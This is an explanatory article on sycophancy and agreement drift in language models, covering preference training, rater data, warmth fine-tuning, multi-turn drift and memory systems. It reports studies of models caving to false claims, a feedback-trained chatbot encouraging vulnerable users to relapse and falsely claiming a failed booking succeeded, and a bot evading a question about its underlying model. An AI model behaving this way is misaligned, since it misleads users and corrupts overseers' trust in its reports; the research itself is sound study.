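# Sycophancy and agreement drift in deployed language models, and whether penalising drift would change how they are trained

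## What sycophancy and agreement drift are

Sycophancy is a large language model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear when evidence or good judgement points elsewhere. Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Agreement drift is a related pattern in which a model's stated position moves towards the user's view, or the view prevailing in its context, without new evidence that warrants the move. The context is all the text a model works from when it writes a reply, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results. Unlike sycophancy, which can occur in a single reply, drift requires an earlier position.

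### How developers make an assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no settled way of answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of ideal responses, then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals reflect whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

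Preference training is the part of this process that adjusts a model towards answers that people, or models used in their place, rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate every answer produced during training, so developers usually collect a limited set of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

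Developers test a candidate model before release. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a small share of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Some of these measures are also operating metrics, the numbers a company uses to run its business, such as weekly users or retention. A launch gate is a test result that a model must achieve to be released. For major launches, the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards.

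Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, turned out too flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday.

### What counts as sycophancy

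In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) traces how the word entered AI research. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra used it for a model that would do whatever makes people happy in the short term, regardless of later consequences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues applied it to models that repeat back a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues supplied the now popular definition of favouring responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Most researchers have since dropped motive from the definition, because they can observe what a model writes but usually not anything like an intention behind it.

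In the plainest case of sycophancy, a model agrees with a user's factual error. For example, a user writes "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney, right?" and the model agrees, although it would have named Canberra if asked neutrally. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) test for sycophantic agreement only where the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, because otherwise the error may come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

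A flip is a change in the model's stated answer or stance after the user objects. Here the model has already said Canberra, the user disagrees, and the model changes its answer. A flip is not in itself a fault, since it is correct for a model to abandon a mistake because the user has explained it.

Social sycophancy is unwarranted approval of a person's actions, feelings or self-image, on questions that no fact can settle. For example, a user says they read their partner's private messages and asks whether that was reasonable, and the model warmly endorses it. To judge the reply, a researcher has to compare it with what sensible people would say, even though sensible people disagree about such questions.

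A friendly tone is distinct from sycophancy and usually harmless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, allows an assistant to empathise with why a user holds a view but not to change its stance solely to agree (OpenAI, 2025). One example concerns a haiku about McRib fries in a hotel room. The approved and rejected replies are both warm about the poem, but only the approved one mentions that it breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

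### Drift in a conversation and change between versions

During a conversation, the model stays the same and only the context grows. If the assistant's assessment of a business plan becomes more favourable over twenty messages in which the user expresses enthusiasm but provides no new figures, that is agreement drift. A fresh chat with an empty context would normally return to the original assessment.

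A new model version differs from drift because the developer has altered the model, and users meet the altered behaviour from their first message. The GPT-4o update was a change of this kind. A rollback can undo such a change, but it doesn't fix drift that the older version also shows. Researchers study drift by comparing early and late answers from one model, and study version changes by giving two versions the same prompt. Memory features, which carry information about a user from one chat to the next, make the distinction somewhat less clear. OpenAI reported cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

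Agreement drift is different from "alignment drift", a term Yao (2026) uses in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* for outputs that depend less and less on the user's current message and more on the history of the interaction. Alignment drift need not involve agreement. In Yao's example, an assistant keeps pressing an exhausted user to finish a report after the user has repeatedly refused.

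### Two objections, one good argument

Suppose a user asks an assistant at what temperature water will boil on their stove, and the assistant answers 100 °C. The user replies, "No, it's lower than that," without giving a reason. The assistant apologises and says 90 °C. The user then explains that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding air pressure, and that their kitchen is in La Paz, about 3,600 metres above sea level, where air pressure is roughly two-thirds of its sea-level value. The assistant revises its answer to about 88 °C.

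The move from 100 to 90 °C is sycophantic because the assistant had been given no reason to make it, even though 90 was much closer to the truth. The move to 88 is legitimate updating, a change of position that the user's argument or expertise justifies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true and good evidence can point the wrong way.

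Or almost no reason. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as a piece of evidence, and they use Bayes' rule to say how far that evidence should move an estimate. For a hypothesis X and evidence E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Let X be "100 °C is wrong for this pan" and let E be the user's objection, given without a reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X starts with a probability of 5%, and that users object to half of wrong answers but only a tenth of right ones. E then raises the probability of X to about 21%, which is enough to justify asking where the kitchen is but not nearly enough to justify announcing a new temperature. The altitude practically settles the question. An assistant that still insisted on 100 °C after hearing it would be showing overcorrection,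 which means needless disagreement, coldness or stubbornness produced by training against sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues isolate the sycophantic part of a shift by attributing the same opinion to an unnamed third party and then to the user. They count as sycophancy any extra shift that occurs when the opinion is the user's. This works best where the user has no special access to the facts. In the boiling-water case, a little of the extra shift would be justified, because someone standing at the stove knows more about that pan than a stranger does.

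### The mirroring claim

The mirroring claim is related to these definitions but much stronger. The claim is that an assistant's stated positions depend mainly on who is talking to it and on the views around it, and only weakly on evidence. Because this is a claim about relative influence, a collection of sycophantic answers would not establish it, however long. Supporting it would require showing that answers shift a lot when only the speaker changes and barely shift when only the evidence changes.

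The most obvious source of pressure is the user, who may state a view, reveal a political identity or push back. Accumulated context can also exert pressure, even when the user holds no opinion. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly, and added a statement backing a wrong option. The models changed their answers more often when the statement came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers tended to choose the option backed by whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy.

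In another experiment, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the answers about as much in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were simply adjusting their answers to suit whoever would read them.

These results are mixed evidence for the mirroring claim. False statements in the context changed the models' answers, but the models followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy rose, which is roughly how a model sensitive to evidence would behave. The questions were factual and had answer keys, so the experiment provides little evidence about politics or personal conduct.

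The remaining pressure comes from the views that the operator or the wider culture favours. An operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the platform (OpenAI itself) first, the developer's second and the user's third. An example in the April 2025 Spec shows how far a developer's instructions can go. A company tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, a user asks directly, and OpenAI marks "I'm not sure" as the compliant answer. Culture has a more diffuse influence, through pretraining text, the tastes of the people who rate answers and the default manner a developer chooses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that no single default personality could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users across all cultures.

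This third kind of pressure is easy to miss in testing. An assistant that kept to its operator's position against every user would score well for resisting users, but the mirroring claim could still apply to it.

### One word for several behaviours

Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours to call sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table shows how many papers cover each kind; one paper can count in several cells.

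| What the model responds to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that someone can check | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions, preferences and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

The literature is thus mostly about models openly giving in on checkable claims. A model can also slowly soften a correct assessment over several turns without reversing it in any single reply. This is implicit sycophancy, and a test that counts only reversals would not detect it.

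Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback scored highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while person-directed behaviours expressed only implicitly, through tone or softened feedback, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Nearly all the researchers (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less about particular behaviours. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.96 for the group average. The group's ordering is therefore stable, even though individuals draw the boundary of sycophancy in quite different places. Academics made up 84% of the sample, so it is unclear whether the staff who design companies' own tests would draw it differently.

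*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that sycophancy means seeking human approval, yet none of the measurement methods it reviewed checked how people perceive the model's behaviour. Where nobody has measured perception, the paper recommends the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". That seems too strict for factual cases, since a model that gives in to a patient about a wrong drug dose does harm whether or not the patient feels flattered. The recommendation is more convincing for praise and validation.

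Policy documents use "sycophancy" even more loosely. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of harms and questions for companies, applies the word to excessive agreement, flattery and mirroring of user views. A California bill, SB 1119, instead classifies behaviour by its effect, namely whether it is likely to impair the user's autonomy or decision-making.

These differences make studies hard to compare. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which scores emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in requests for advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues argue that both benchmarks can be right because they measure different things. They make the same point about GPT-5, which did badly on ELEPHANT even though OpenAI launched it in August 2025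 with changes meant to reduce sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues' work on models' internals fits this reading, since they found that they could turn sycophantic agreement up or down separately from sycophantic praise. A developer can therefore train away most factual capitulation without reducing flattery, and a reader who sees only that "sycophancy fell by half" can't tell which behaviour changed.

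## How training on human preferences rewards agreement

Preference training starts with a rater who reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Suppose the prompt comes from a user who believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and wants to know more. One answer agrees with the claim and the other politely corrects it. The rater usually gives no reason, so a vote for the first answer looks the same in the data whether the rater shared the misconception, liked the tone or was in a hurry.

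### From choices to a reward

A reward model turns many such choices into a score r(x, y) for any answer y to a prompt x. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry rule, which links the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%. Conversely, if raters prefer A with probability P, the gap is ln(P / (1 − P)). Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

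Suppose, for illustration, that raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. This bias would be hard to notice by watching the raters work.

### From the reward to a changed model

Training then raises the model's average reward while charging it for straying from its starting point. Writing p for the model's probabilities and p_ref for those of the starting model, training maximises:

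average reward − beta × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty is there because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that raters saw. A smaller beta makes straying cheaper. For each prompt, the best possible trade-off is:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of p*, the objective is beta × ln Z(x) − beta × KL(p ‖ p*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the optimum.

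In the illustration, let beta be 0.1 and let the starting model agree with the user 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement start at 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 1.85. The trained model therefore agrees with a false claim about 65% of the time, even though the raters were almost indifferent.

The jump is so large because dividing by 0.1 amounts to raising the raters' 55:45 odds to the tenth power. Other values of beta give quite different results from the same raters:

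| Beta | Factor applied to the odds | Final chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The effect is equally strong in the other direction. If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 45% of the time, training with beta at 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

This toy case gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when scores vary within each group. (Their beta is the reciprocal of the one used here.) If the starting model agrees with probability q, the change in that probability is:

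q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / beta) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. The numbers from the illustration again give a rise of 45 points. The formula also implies that training has little room to shift a starting model that almost always agrees or almost always corrects, since q(1 − q) is then close to zero. Because exponentials give most weight to the highest scores, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can raise agreement even when corrections score better on average.

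A headline figure like 55% can mislead for a similar reason. When optimisation is weak, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds across pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. If raters lean 55:45 towards agreement in nine of ten such pairs but favour the correction 95:5 in the tenth, the tenth outweighs the other nine and training reduces agreement.

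Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, which the reward models then scored. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but less on the remaining prompts, which were the majority.

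### What raters choose

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who had first introduced themselves as holding some view on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. Later papers cite this work as evidence that sycophancy grows with model size and that RLHF may contribute to it. Perez and colleagues suggested that flawed human preferences might be a cause, but there was little evidence for this at the time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested the hypothesis in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

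"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested five assistants available in 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. The assistants also accepted users' claims that a famous poem was by the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

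To find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. A 6-point gain would raise an even chance of winning to 56%, close to the 55% in the illustration.

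The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave more mixed results. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored them lower 45% of the time. Human raters, who were crowdworkers and had not written the prompts, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Yet best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* is therefore evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy, though people often cite it for a stronger claim.

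Newer data complicate the claim about size. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a confident wrong claim from a supposed expert. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of wrong claims that the model adopted fell from 94% at 1.5 billion parameters to 69% at 7 billion and 36% at 14 billion. For Gemma 3, it fell from 79% at 4 billion to 40% at 27 billion. Greater knowledge surely explains part of the drop, because the smallest Qwen model got only 44% of the questions right even without pressure. Perez and colleagues asked about opinions, where knowing more offers less protection, so both findings can hold.

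Researchers at Meta have since gone back to the raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
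| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was reasonable, since it was often strong where the user's claim was valid. When the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly below it in Community Alignment. "Human preference" is therefore too broad an explanation, because much depends on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

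Even justified agreement could cause trouble, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user was right may learn to reward agreement itself. The Meta audit can't show how often that happens, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the preference labels they examined.

Researchers trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap was a third of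 a point at step 10 and grew throughout training, as the theory predicts. The effect is small, though, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Paid raters choose between answers, but a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't directly apply. Other methods can learn from these unpaired ratings. The person giving the rating is also the person the answer was about. A user who has just been told that their plan is bad has a stake that a crowdworker lacks, and may never find out whether the advice was sound. Developers like these ratings because they are free, plentiful and close to measuring customer satisfaction, which is a commercial goal.

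Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own prompts will teach a reward model more agreement than independent raters would, because they tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. The Meta figures offer partial support at best. Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with mistaken moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but the crowdworkers' overall tilt towards agreement was slightly larger, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

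*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The researchers put a safety-trained Llama model through repeated rounds of conversation, feedback and retraining, with another language model playing the users and giving the feedback. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. On political questions, the model already agreed with users a good deal, and training extended this to extreme views.

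Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while treating everyone else appropriately. Averages across users can hide this behaviour, and the retrained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard sycophancy tests.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real products. The researchers wrote the susceptible users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings reliably rewarded the harmful behaviour. Real users rarely rate responses, and they do so for varied reasons. The experiment shows what optimisation does with exploitable feedback, but not how much of the feedback companies collect is exploitable.

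In December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General wrote to 13 AI companies, warning that giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make models more sycophantic. The letter relies on research by Sharma and colleagues and on OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, so it adds legal pressure but no new evidence.

### Training for warmth

A model can also become more sycophantic without raters or a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

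The warm models' error rates were 8.6 points higher than the originals' on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia, and the average increase across four tests was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above this average.) When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Since it was also about 7 points higher on plain questions with no stated belief, only around 4 points of the difference seem specific to sycophancy. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points.

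To test whether any retraining on so small a dataset would do similar damage, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions better. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest, which scored lower on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

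Developers who train a model to be friendly may thus also make it somewhat sycophantic, even if every training example is accurate. Why this happens is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so models may pick up the two habits together from human writing. They also suggest that earlier preference training may have already linked the two. All five models had already been through their developers' usual training, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

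### Agreement before preference training

The rival explanation is that models learn to agree from pretraining text, or from the example answers developers use to teach them to follow instructions. Testing this requires copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which the big commercial developers don't publish. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models whose developers do publish these copies. It tested each copy with SycEval's factual rebuttals, ELEPHANT's requests for advice, and Perez and colleagues' opinion test, on which a neutral model would score 50%.

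| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
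| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. The pretrained models already sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time. They also gave way most often on SycEval, but social sycophancy jumped at an intermediate stage, by the time the models had learned from example answers, so pretraining doesn't fully explain sycophancy either. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward didn't depend on anyone's preferences.

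These results are consistent with the mathematics. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, preference training will push in both directions and the averages may hardly move. Yang and colleagues also found signs of the bias that Sharma and colleagues described. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing, and in the preference data the chosen answers matched it more closely than the rejected ones did. However, the example answers showed the pattern about as strongly on average, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many of them.

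Yang and colleagues conclude that responsibility lies more with developers, who choose the training examples, than with the people who rate answers. Their case is good for these three models but weaker for ChatGPT or Claude, which are far larger and whose developers may optimise much harder against their reward models. The example answers also complicate the conclusion, because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of them. Some of the agreement that the small models learned from the examples may therefore have come from the frontier models' raters. A clean test would need example answers that no preference-trained model had helped to write, which the three open recipes don't provide.

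## How agreement grows during a conversation and follows prevailing views

Because a model's weights, the numbers that turn a context into a reply, stay fixed during a conversation, any drift has to come from the growing context. If s is the system prompt, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the user's messages, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's earlier replies, the model draws its third reply from:

p(y₃ | s, u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, u₃)

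*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as the difference between a model's answers to a question x with an empty context, p(y | x, ∅), and its answers once a context c has built up, p(y | x, c). The context may come from someone arguing with the model or from documents the model read for a task. The definition also covers actions, such as which software tool the model chooses.

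### Why a concession tends to stick

Suppose an assistant calls a business plan risky, the user replies with more enthusiasm, and the assistant then writes that the margins do look better on a second reading. That sentence becomes part of the text the model continues. Speakers in training text mostly stand by what they have just said, so the assistant is now probably less likely to call the plan risky again. Stored memories can have a similar effect, but they appear at the start of a new chat without the discussion that produced them.

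Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, describe conversations as Markov chains, in which the chance of each state depends on the state before it. To see how this can produce growing agreement, take some invented numbers. A model that agreed in its last reply agrees again 90% of the time, and one that didn't agree does so 20% of the time. If aₜ is the chance of agreement at reply t, then:

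aₜ₊₁ = 0.9aₜ + 0.2(1 − aₜ) = 0.2 + 0.7aₜ

Agreement starts at 20%, rises to 34%, 44% and 51% over the next three replies, and levels off at about 67%, even though the user pushes no harder at the end than at the beginning. A model's tendency to repeat its previous response can also protect a correct answer. If a model that agreed did so again 80% of the time, but one that held firm did so again 95% of the time, agreement would stay at 20%.

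Across three model families and six datasets, Simhi and colleagues found that persistence in behaviour correlated strongly with how consistent the model's internal representations were from one turn to the next. Because the datasets cover several kinds of behaviour, the finding supports persistence in general but doesn't show that conversations pull models towards agreement.

### When both speakers are models

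The clearest record of agreement rising turn by turn comes from conversations between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and free college, for 20 turns. The system prompt told one model that it believed in the proposal and the other that it believed the opposite. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. GPT-OSS-20B then scored each turn.

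| Measure | Scale | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous turn | −1 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Rebuttal | 0 to 1 | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Elaboration of the previous point | 0 to 1 | 0.156 | 0.354 |
| Hedging | 0 to 1 | 0.387 | 0.098 |
| Appeal to logic over feeling | −1 to 1 | 0.411 | −0.188 |

The agreement scale runs from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for explicit endorsement, so a score of 0.279 is not a 28% agreement rate. It means that speakers assigned opposing positions already leaned slightly towards agreement when the debate opened. As the debate went on, they hedged less and relied less on logic, so better arguments are unlikely to explain the growing agreement.

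Agreement varied widely between models. When debating copies of themselves, Nemotron averaged 0.837 on agreement and Grok 4.1 only 0.123. Each model also settled into a distinctive style, which Ko and Geiping call an "attractor", a term borrowed from physics. When they paired different models, the two speakers' final replies were on average 23.6% closer in wording than when each model debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved slightly further apart. Claude Haiku changed least, and its partners tended to pick up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

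A model can also sound more agreeable without changing its position. After every turn, each speaker rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5, and the ratings followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral from whichever side they had been assigned, GPT sometimes moved from opposing a proposal towards supporting it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, each model settled at its own level, with Grok more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. The rise from 0.279 to 0.688 is therefore good evidence that debates between models become friendlier, but much weaker evidence that the models' stated positions drift towards agreement.

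How much of this applies to human users is unknown. The mechanism should carry over, because an assistant's earlier replies remain in its context whoever it is talking to. But in these debates both speakers were models with a tendency to agree, so each could reinforce the other's agreement. A person may keep their position, bring in an outside fact or leave. Most of the models were also small, cheap versions. The numbers therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of how ChatGPT would behave in an hour-long conversation with a person.

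### The same question with and without a history

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using real users' histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask a chatbot, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a short memory profile based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

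| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, but the full histories did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than anything the models learned about the students. That would explain how a summary could have a larger effect than the conversations it came from.

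They also tried filling the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. This raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For GPT 4.1 Mini, irrelevant text thus did about as much as the student's own history. Whatever causes that, it can't be mirroring of the user. (Llama's figures need extra caution, because many of the long contexts reduced it to gibberish and the researchers had to discard them.)

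The results were different for politics. The students rated how closely the models' explanations of US policies, written with and without the students' histories, matched their own views. History made no significant difference on average. When the model could infer a student's politics accurately, the match improved by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Claude's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. Of the study's results, this one best fits the mirroring claim, although it covers only two models and the effect is modest.

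For a second experiment, reported in *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic chats in which a user reveals a misconception about science or medicine, or a dubious moral rule. They then asked a related multiple-choice question, supplying the chat either in full or as processed by one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief favoured.

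| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. Rates are above zero even when a model is given only the question, because its answers vary a little between runs.

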